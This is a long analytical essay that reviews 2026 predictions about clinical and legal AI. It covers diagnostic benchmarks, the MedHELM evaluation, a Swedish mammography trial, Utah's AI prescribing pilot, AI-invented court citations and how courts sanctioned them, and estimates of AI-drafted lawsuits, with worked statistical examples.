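The standard error is five percentage points, so another 100 simulations could easily give 52% or 68%. Running 10,000 simulations would shrink the error to half a point, but it would not correct a model trained on data from a hospital where patients returned unusually often. A doctor who relies on the estimate could overtreat someone at low risk or miss someone at high risk.

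They therefore want developers to report how well a model is calibrated. About 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should have the predicted outcome. The C-index doesn't test this, since doubling every risk estimate would leave patients ranked in the same order. They also propose checks on rare events, on unfinished simulations and on patients unlike those in the training data. Finally, they propose checking for shortcuts. A model might predict death from an administrative code for discharge to a hospice, which only repeats what a doctor had already concluded.

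Shah predicted in the outlook that models able to forecast disease without task-specific labels would become more common. Some already existed. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites 2025 studies in which models trained on tens of millions of health records forecast future diagnoses without retraining for each disease. In his commentary, Shah warns about how doctors use such forecasts, which doesn't contradict his prediction.

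### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results on rare diseases in Science from a system called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Most medical AI gets all of a patient's information at once, but MAI-DxO starts with little, selects questions and tests, and updates its diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

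It does this by having one general-purpose language model play five doctors (字母榜, 2026, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*). One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between these diseases. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

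One case shows how the panel can help. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

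The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published, and on a second set of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| Who made the diagnosis | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
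| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
| Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| Physicians in the emergency comparison | – | 47% |

MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate as physicians who could look things up, which is the fairer comparison. Journals publish unusual cases, and a system that quickly diagnoses scurvy might do badly with ordinary patients, so the emergency cases also matter. The gap on those was smaller but still large.

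The physicians in the study were generalists working alone. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The result therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than a good hospital. It may matter more where patients can't easily see a specialist.

The study also left out much of a doctor's job, because it used written cases in which somebody had already noticed and recorded the findings. Real patients forget things and describe their symptoms badly. Nobody received treatment in the simulation, so it can't show whether using MAI-DxO would help more patients recover. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO got 81% of the difficult cases right at less than half the estimated cost of other AI systems, but no hospital has saved that money yet. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical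 Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

### General-purpose models and specialist tools

MAI-DxO's medical skill comes mainly from general-purpose models, so it is not the kind of model Langlotz predicted. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of cases right without the panel, at an estimated medical cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, accuracy rose only to 79.9%, but the cost fell by about 70% to $2,397. A more expensive setting reached 85.5%. The panel helped other models more, and the average gain was 11 percentage points.

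That version appeared in June 2025, six months before the outlook, so general-purpose models could already diagnose very hard written cases when Langlotz expected a breakthrough from medical models.

Another study in Science, from spring 2026, had similar results. OpenAI's o1, also a general-purpose model, got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so newer models might do better. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

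A 2026 paper in Nature Medicine compared general-purpose models with two specialist tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, and found that the general-purpose models did better on medical benchmarks, including the researchers' own set of "real clinical queries". The blogger galsapir (2026) objects in *what did they actually measure?* that the paper claims to measure how good the systems are for medicine but measures something much narrower.

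The objection has some merit, because doctors use tools like OpenEvidence partly to find the research behind an answer. If two systems recommend the same dose but only one links to the supporting trial, a test that grades only the recommendation would score them equally, although a careful doctor would prefer the one with the link. But the objection doesn't help Langlotz much, because a large advantage from medical training data should have shown up in the answers.

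Microsoft still seems to believe in specialist models. It is building one with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and expects the model to improve Copilot Health, its consumer product, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Such a model could eventually be what Langlotz described. Specialist models may also do better with scans, sleep recordings and other data that chatbots rarely process.

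Langlotz's prediction did not come true in 2026. AI became very good at diagnosing rare diseases in tests, but mostly through general-purpose models, and no model trained on health data had an effect comparable to ChatGPT's. He wrote "soon", so a breakthrough in 2027 would mean he was right about the direction but early.

### What MedHELM tests

Altman said hospital executives faced a "tsunami of noise" from startups. He expected people to start developing ways to judge a product's technical features, the population it was trained on, its effect on staff, its return on investment, patient satisfaction and the quality of the resulting decisions.

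Researchers were already working on the technical part. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) appeared in Nature Medicine on 20 January, but the journal had received it in June 2025. MedHELM extends HELM, the Stanford benchmarking project that Shah had named as an example for health care to follow in Stanford HAI's predictions for 2025.

Near-perfect scores on medical exams are weak evidence of how well a model does tasks like writing up a visit or choosing a billing code. MedHELM therefore starts from a list of tasks that people in health care do. The first draft had 98 tasks, and the final list, after review by 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, has 121 in 22 groups. MedHELM uses 37 benchmarks, with at least one for each group. Fourteen of the datasets are private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep developers from training on the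 answers.

They tested nine language models. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of work | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Helping with medical research | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53 | 0.63 |

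The models were good at writing and weaker at calculations, database queries and billing codes. Knowing this is useful to a hospital because startups sell products for all of these jobs. A general ranking can also mislead buyers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than 86% of models on general tests but only 44% on medical ones.

MedHELM's headline figure is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model beats another on the same benchmark. Win rates can exaggerate the differences between models, because a model that loses every comparison narrowly has a win rate of zero. OpenAI's o3-mini won 66% of its comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%, but their average scores were 0.77 and 0.68.

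Free-text answers are also hard to grade. MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. In a small sample of 56 answers, the jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, scoring 0.47 against 0.43 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores indicate only moderate agreement. A much simpler method that compares the text with a reference answer scored 0.44.

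The tested models were also old by the time the results came out. The newest Claude model in the study was 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, while ChatGPT had reached GPT-5.2 by January 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’* notes. It helps that others can add newer models to the researchers' public leaderboard, but the delay still illustrates the trouble with benchmarking that Shah predicted.

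### From test scores to hospital work

The State of Clinical AI report, also from January 2026, covers more of Altman's list. ARISE, a research network at Stanford and Harvard, reviewed the most influential studies of 2025 to see which results held up in practice. The report therefore describes the situation when Altman made his prediction.

Handler describes several cases in which models with high exam scores did worse when the task changed. In one experiment, researchers rewrote exam questions so that the right choice became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but some leading models lost more than a third of their accuracy, probably because they had learned in part to recognize familiar answers. Performance also fell when models had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision. MAI-DxO's later results suggest that developers have made progress on that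 problem, at least in simulations.

A review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that medical exams are popular because they are the easiest tests to get. (Whether benchmarks measure what they claim is also a problem in law.)

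Handler reports that the evidence was stronger for early warnings. One hospital system used vital signs from wearable sensors to predict that patients were getting worse, 8 to 24 hours earlier than the standard alerts. In Kenya, a program that checked urgent care visits in the background reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. But doctors may rely on AI too much. In several studies, they followed wrong advice even when they could have spotted the mistake, and their decisions were worse than without AI.

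An accurate product can also fail because it is annoying to use. Jonathan Chen, one of the report's leaders, said that "friction is winning", according to Intelligibberish's *Stanford-Harvard Report Finds Clinical AI Isn't Living Up to the Hype* (2026). Some programs with 99% accuracy on scans fail in hospitals because doctors have to log in several times or wait for slow pages. A benchmark would not measure these delays. If a program saves a doctor 20 seconds per scan but takes 30 seconds to open each time, the doctor loses 10 seconds on every scan.

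Researchers have started to build benchmarks closer to this kind of work. MedAgentBench puts AI agents into a simulated record system, where they have to find patient data and order tests. The best model in the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Current models are several generations newer. In July, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather argued in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (2026) that tests should also cover an agent's reasoning, the safety of each step and resource use. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis after an unnecessary biopsy would do well on a test that scores only the final answer. In October, Shah and Chen wrote for Stanford HAI that they had spent three years making benchmarks harder and more realistic.

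### A trial with 106,000 women

A randomized trial in real clinics gives much stronger evidence than any of these benchmarks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, reports the full results of a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. The AI rated each scan's risk, and most low-risk scans then went to one radiologist instead of two.

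The trial followed the women to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These include tumors that the screening missed. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported in January. These figures address several items on Altman's list, including the quality of decisions and the effect on staff.

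Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two percentages imply that for every 100 interval cancers without AI, radiologists found about 282 cancers at screening. An equally large group with AI would have had 88 interval cancers and about 363 found at screening. So AI helped to find roughly 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 69 may have been tumors that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. The trial doesn't show whether fewer women will die.

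In a German study in the State of Clinical AI report, radiologists using AI also found more cancers without more false alarms, but the evidence is weaker because they chose when to consult the AI.

The Swedish trial tested a specialized program for reading mammograms, not a chatbot or one of the new foundation models. The best evidence that medical AI benefits patients therefore comes from an older kind of system, partly because a trial of this size takes years. If a trial of MAI-DxO started now, hospitals might already be using something better by the time it reported results.

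Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that decades of work on improving health care are a reason for caution. Hospitals have long measured processes, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug, in the hope that good processes lead to good outcomes. A correct diagnosis in a simulation is at best a process measure, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to a treatment that works.

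Altman's prediction partly came true. Researchers developed better ways to evaluate medical AI, but much of this work had begun before 2026. In October 2025, Handler (2025) reported on a JAMA summit where more than 60 experts, including Shah, worked out what responsible medical AI should look like. The new tools measure a model's abilities far better than they measure return on investment, disruption for staff or patients' happiness. There is little evidence that ordinary hospitals use these tools, though this would be much easier to check if hospitals published a list of all their AI products, as Raji suggested.

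### Free tools for doctors and patients

Shah's prediction concerned who chooses the AI a doctor uses. A hospital may take a year to complete security reviews, contracts and training before it buys a program, while a doctor can install a free app in a minute. Shah cited OpenEvidence, which summarizes medical research, and Atropos Health, which answers clinical questions, as tools that already reached doctors directly.

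By January 2026, according to Handler, OpenEvidence had become the dominant tool that doctors consult while treating patients. Handler took this as a sign that doctors were often bypassing their hospitals' IT departments. OpenAI had announced a version of ChatGPT for health, and Microsoft has Copilot Health. Chatbots now assess symptoms, answer questions about drugs and coach people with chronic diseases, and they are spreading faster than almost any other kind of medical AI.

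Some of this use breaks hospital rules. Intelligibberish reports that the State of Clinical AI researchers use the term "shadow AI" for physicians' use of unauthorized consumer apps on their phones instead of approved tools. Neither account includes the number of physicians who do this. A doctor who types a patient's history into a consumer app may send private data to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. If the app then gives bad advice, the hospital may never learn that AI was involved.

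Doctors have good reasons to use unapproved AI apps. If the approved tool needs three logins and the app on a phone answers at once, a ban mostly punishes doctors who are trying to save time. A hospital that wants to stop this "shadow AI" probably has to offer an approved tool that is equally convenient.

Patients who use a chatbot on their own have no professional to catch its mistakes. They may trust a confident answer from a system that knows little about their medical history, or see a doctor too late. But many people have no doctor they can easily ask, and in some simulated consultations chatbots did about as well as physicians, or better. Handler notes that few studies check whether these tools lead to fewer missed diagnoses or better health. Companies can easily count how often people return to an app, but a patient who returns every day may be getting good advice or may be anxious.

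Handler reports that the US Food and Drug Administration signaled looser oversight of some software that helps clinicians make decisions, which leaves developers and hospitals more responsible for safety.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, companies can offer AI prescribing to patients without going through a hospital, but they need the regulator's approval. Early in 2026, the state began a pilot that let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. A second pilot began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first for the United States, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

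The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

How much can 500 reviews reveal? If the AI makes a serious mistake with a share p of patients, and the physician recognizes every mistake, the chance of seeing at least one among n patients is:

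1 − (1 − p)^n

If one patient in 100 gets a bad prescription, 500 reviews have a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem. If it is one in 1,000, the chance is only 39%. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm. For drugs such as blood thinners, where a rare mistake can kill, the state would need many more reviews before loosening its oversight.

Unlike OpenEvidence or a health chatbot, the pilot operates under conditions Utah set in advance, and the state can stop it. The pilot also produces evidence because physicians record the AI's errors. When an app spreads informally from doctor to doctor, there is no such record unless the developer keeps one.

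Shah's main prediction came true. Developers went directly to doctors and patients, and their tools spread quickly. He deserves only moderate credit, because OpenEvidence was already doing this when he wrote. Developers also still work with hospitals. Microsoft has its own consumer health product but is working with the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess, because it needs hospitals for data and trials with real patients.

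## AI in legal work and the courts

Lawyers, like doctors, can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to approve it. When a chatbot's mistake gets into a court filing, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for it, and the judge's decision about it is usually public. Law therefore provides unusually good evidence of what goes wrong when people rely on AI.

Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, wrote in Lynch's article that law firms and courts might stop asking whether AI can write and start asking "How well, on what, and at what risk?" He expected standardized legal tests to become "table stakes", the minimum an AI product needs to compete. The tests would measure things like accuracy, reliable citations, turnaround time and the risk of exposing confidential legal advice. He also thought firms could pay more attention to the time AI saves in their everyday work.

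Nyarko also predicted that AI would take on harder work, such as reasoning across many documents. A lawyer preparing for trial may have to piece together facts from thousands of emails and find earlier court decisions that weaken the client's case. He expected AI systems to do more of this and to show where each point came from.

### How to grade a legal memo

Two good legal memos about the same dispute can differ in almost every sentence, so they are harder to grade against an answer key than a multiple-choice exam. Nyarko named two methods for grading such work on a large scale and a benchmark built around similar ideas.

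In model-as-judge evaluation, a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, as MedHELM's jury does, and a tool's result is its average score over many tasks. This is cheap and fast, but the judge may reward the wrong things. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in June on a study led by the University of Cambridge, in which three leading models graded 761 real undergraduate papers. Their accuracy, compared with human examiners, was only 35% to 65%. They pulled marks toward the middle and favored long papers with a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Models might misjudge legal briefs in the same way, since a bad brief can also be long and well written.

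The models gave a paper almost the same mark each time they graded it. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) calls this reliability and distinguishes it from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A ten-word spelling test is very reliable but shows little about how well a student writes. Similarly, a judge model with no access to court records could give a memo full marks every time, even if the memo cites a case that does not exist.

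Pairwise preference ranking avoids scores for single answers. A judge, human or AI, sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. A common way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tool a strength s:

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose three tools each write a memo on the same 30 disputes, and a judge compares every pair:

| Comparison | Result | Chance from the formula |
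|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 20 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | B wins 20 of 30 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | A wins 24 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. Strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well, because only the ratios matter. The ranking therefore shows how the tools compare but not whether any is good enough to use. A would still rank first if all the memos cited invented cases. Neither this method nor MedHELM's win rate measures how much better the chosen answer is. If a tool writes slightly clearer memos than its rival for nine clients but misses a filing deadline in the tenth client's memo, its win rate is 90%, even though the tenth client may lose the case.

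GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares AI with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law. An expert in the occupation looks at a model's work and a professional's work without knowing which is which, and decides whether one is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

Because the comparison is with a professional, a high score means more than first place in a ranking of chatbots. But an average over 44 occupations is of little use to a law firm, and each occupation has only about 30 tasks. If a model wins or ties half of the legal ones, and each task counts once, the standard error is:

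√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

Scores on the legal tasks have an error of nine percentage points, so a model that scores 45% may be as good as one that scores 55%. GDPval's tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a real client may not know which facts matter.

### Tests of legal research

General-purpose chatbots used to be very bad at legal research. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots gave false information about federal court cases at rates from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Companies that sell legal research tools tried to solve this problem with retrieval, in which the tool searches a database of real law and the model answers from the results.

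*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, found that retrieval helped but serious problems remained. For example, Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. The version published in 2025 put the rate of such errors at 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

By October 2025, ChatGPT was scoring 80% on a legal research test from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, while lawyers scored 71% on the same questions. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a blog post by the law firm DK Law, reports these figures and argues that the remaining mistakes have become more dangerous because people no longer expect them. The scores also count all wrong answers the same, so a lawyer's blank answer loses as much as a chatbot's invented case, even though only the invented case can end up in a brief.

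The most informative test from 2026 is about catching such errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into legal briefs and asked five models to find them in 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5 did best when it worked as an agent that could search for the cited cases. It had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found that share of the errors, but an F1 score of only 55.0%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

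F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If both figures come from the same totals, precision was about 41%. Among excerpts with 100 errors, the checker would find 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. That could still save time, since checking 200 citations is faster than checking 2,000, but a lawyer could not delete everything it flags without checking.

*Legal Hallucination*, the study's project page, reports that the agent reliably spotted nonexistent cases and wrong case names. The agent was much worse at finding wrong page references, misquotations and real cases that do not support the argument. It also found citation errors in briefs filed before language models existed, so not every bad citation comes from AI.

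GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It had trouble reaching some court decisions because they are in commercial databases, which also puts people who can't afford a subscription at a disadvantage.

### Invented citations

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became a famous warning, but the problem kept growing. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that by late December 2025, a database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, contained an estimated 712 court decisions about AI-fabricated material, about 90% of them from that year. In November 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the number at more than 2,000. Most of these decisions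 involve people without a lawyer.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker had listed 2,203 cases by October. Of these, 1,264 were from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined.

Charlotin's database includes only cases in which a court dealt with false material from AI, so it misses mistakes that nobody noticed. The count can also rise without a higher error rate, because more people now use AI for their filings, and judges and opponents have probably become better at spotting fake cases.

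Liu and colleagues found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer and may do better, especially when they can search court records.

### Penalties and new rules

Judges have raised the penalties for lawyers. In March 2026, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that another federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case over false citations in three filings.

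Some judges have been more lenient. A judge in Los Angeles fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that judges in New York have avoided imposing large fines on people without lawyers.

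States have also written new rules. In late May, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to check all AI output, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI. Judges need such policies too, because some of their own orders have contained invented citations and more than 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once by April, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

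Rules like these work best against invented cases, because anyone can check whether a case exists. False statements of law are harder to catch. In a Delaware case from November, a lawyer removed false quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), a blog post by Markus Brinsa. Finding that kind of mistake requires reading the cited decision, which Liu and colleagues' checker also did badly.

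### AI-written complaints in four state courts

Invented citations reveal only the people who use AI carelessly. To estimate how many people use it, researchers at Stanford HAI and the university's RegLab analyzed complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from four state courts. The results appeared in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* on 19 November 2026.

AI detectors look for words and patterns that are more common in AI text than in human writing. Legal documents are difficult for them because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and copy standard passages, and their makers may not have trained the detectors on legal text. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County in California.

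The researchers needed documents they knew were AI-written, so they went to Charlotin's database and took nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations. They added comparison documents and called the resulting benchmark PhantomDocket. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled the filings with fake citations more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why two reference groups help. Suppose a detector flags 5% of complaints from before ChatGPT, 80% of known AI filings and 35% of new complaints. The estimated share of AI-written complaints is:

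(0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

With a looser setting, the detector might flag 20% of the old complaints, 50% of the new ones and 95% of the known AI filings. The estimate would still be 40%, even though the detector flags many more complaints.

In the Santa Clara complaints the Stanford team examined, the share with signs of AI rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reported that the share was also above a third in San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. Among people in Santa Clara who represented themselves, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

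These estimates may be too low, because people who carefully rewrite a chatbot's draft leave fewer signs of its use than people who don't check its citations. They could also be too high if people have started to write like chatbots without using them, though that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 19% to 72% in two years.

Estimating AI use across a whole court is also much safer than accusing one person of it. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written complaints, a court that punished every flagged filer would wrongly punish 30 of every 600 people who wrote their own.

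Studies of federal courts found the same trend at lower levels. In one, the share of filings flagged by a detector rose from 3.5% in 2024 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% by early 2026, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used signs such as typical AI vocabulary and sentences of similar length, and found that the share of flagged complaints had risen by about 10 percentage points. It describes this measure as a proxy, not a detector of AI use. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes research of this kind for relying on Pangram, a commercial detector, when the accuracy test cited to support Pangram included no legal text. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors on court filings partly for this reason.

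More people are also suing without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* shows that their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. AI is a likely cause, but nobody has proved that these people would not have sued without it.

None of this shows whether AI makes complaints better or worse. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve the complaints of people with little access to legal knowledge. He also worried about arguments that cite real cases but are still unreliable.

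### Whether more tests mean better knowledge

Nyarko's prediction is based on the assumption that standardized tests would give buyers the information they need. Stanford research from September 2026, which Stanford HAI presented under the headline *The Tests That Grade AI May Be Getting It Wrong*, gives reasons to doubt this. The Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA described two examples from the research.

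One is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that uses multiple-choice questions with deliberately incomplete information. A question might mention an older and a younger employee and ask which of them forgot a meeting, without giving any clue. The right answer is that nobody can know. Because BBQ also tests reading comprehension, a biased model that notices the missing information will pass, and an unbiased model that overlooks it may fail.

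The other example is safety tests, nearly all of which are in English. Translating them can make a model's safeguards fail, so the translated test may no longer measure safety reliably. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, also said that benchmarks with the same purpose often contradict one another.

Legal tests can go wrong in similar ways. A tool that never cites anything would get a perfect score for citation integrity, because it never invents a citation, but it would be useless for research. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone claims, what the test measured and whether the two match. The Vals AI result supports the claim that ChatGPT answered a set of research questions better than lawyers did, but not the claim that it is a better lawyer, because lawyers also question clients, negotiate and decide which arguments to leave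 out.

The gap is largest for people without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that they may leave out important facts, use everyday words for legal ideas or start from a popular misconception. For example, an employee may wrongly believe that every dismissal without notice is illegal and ask a chatbot to draft a lawsuit. A model that scores well on neatly written exam questions might accept the mistake and base the whole lawsuit on it.

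These problems are also common outside law. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found very few that were rigorous. More evaluation is informative only if the tests resemble the work, and a poor test can do harm by making buyers confident in a bad product.

Good legal tests are also expensive, and the most realistic documents are confidential. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) summarizes a paper on this problem led by Neel Guha of Columbia Law School, which Nyarko and Ho helped to write. They suggest that a public body could run neutral tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for facial recognition. If money is short, they would focus on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot for help.

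### What firms and courts asked for

Nyarko's prediction about rigor was partly right. Courts demanded accuracy in 2026 through larger penalties and new rules, but they mostly asked people to check each filing rather than asking how a product performs on a standard test. He deserves modest credit for it, because judges had been punishing lawyers for fake citations since 2023 and he wrote only that courts "might" change their questions.

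Standardized tests did not become a basic requirement for legal AI. In July, Ho said that "we know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems", and Nyarko's own paper tries to explain why. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers in New York have a duty to understand what their AI tools can and can't do, but the evidence they would need for that does not exist.

The available figures can't establish whether law firms now ask for a return on their investment in AI, because they measure purchases and use, not whether firms track what the tools earn. Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents to a Bloomberg Law survey in spring 2025 said their firms had bought or invested in generative AI. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly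 students, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Returns are also hard to define for firms that charge by the hour. If a lawyer bills $400 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour memo to six hours, the client saves $1,600 and the firm loses that much in fees, unless the lawyer fills the time with other paid work. With a fixed fee, the firm would keep the saving, so the return on the same tool can depend on how a firm bills.

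The prediction about harder work also can't be settled, because Nyarko wrote that the shift had already begun and did not say how far it would go. A few firms using AI to compare documents would be enough to make him right. AI agents can do some of this work, since GPT-5 searched for cited cases and compared them with a brief. But it had trouble detecting when a brief misrepresented a decision, which a lawyer relying on AI for this work needs it to do correctly.

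## Explaining the predictions of scientific AI models

Altman, the bioengineer among the eight contributors, said in Lynch's article that an accurate prediction is not enough in science, because researchers also need to know how the model reached it. He expected "more focus on the archeology of the high-performing neural nets" in 2026, meaning the study of their inner workings. When a model predicts that a mutation causes disease, for example, the prediction comes from a calculation with millions or billions of numbers. A biologist usually has no sources to check, as a lawyer does when an AI-written argument cites court decisions.

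He also thought the year might show whether early or late fusion is the better way to build a model from several kinds of data.

### Early and late fusion

Cells copy genes from DNA into RNA and use the RNA as instructions for making proteins, so a model of a cell may need data on all three. An early-fusion model would learn from all three together, while a late-fusion model would combine three separate models, one for each type of data.

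Late fusion makes updates cheaper. Suppose each separate model costs $10 million to train, the part that joins them costs $100,000, and a single model trained on all the data costs $30 million. If some of the DNA data turns out to be faulty, developers using late fusion can replace the DNA model and keep the others. They will probably have to retrain the joining part too, because the new model's internal numbers won't mean the same as the old one's, so the repair costs $10.1 million. With early fusion, they would have to retrain the whole model for $30 million.

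Early fusion lets the model learn how the kinds of data interact. For example, a disease might affect only people who have a certain DNA variant in a gene and in whom that gene is active, which RNA data would show. If half of the carriers have an active gene, a DNA model gives every carrier a 50% risk. If half of the people with an active gene are carriers, an RNA model gives each of them a 50% risk. Averaging the two predictions gives 50% for someone with both risk factors and 25% for someone with only one. A model trained on both kinds of data could learn the true risks, which are 100% and zero.

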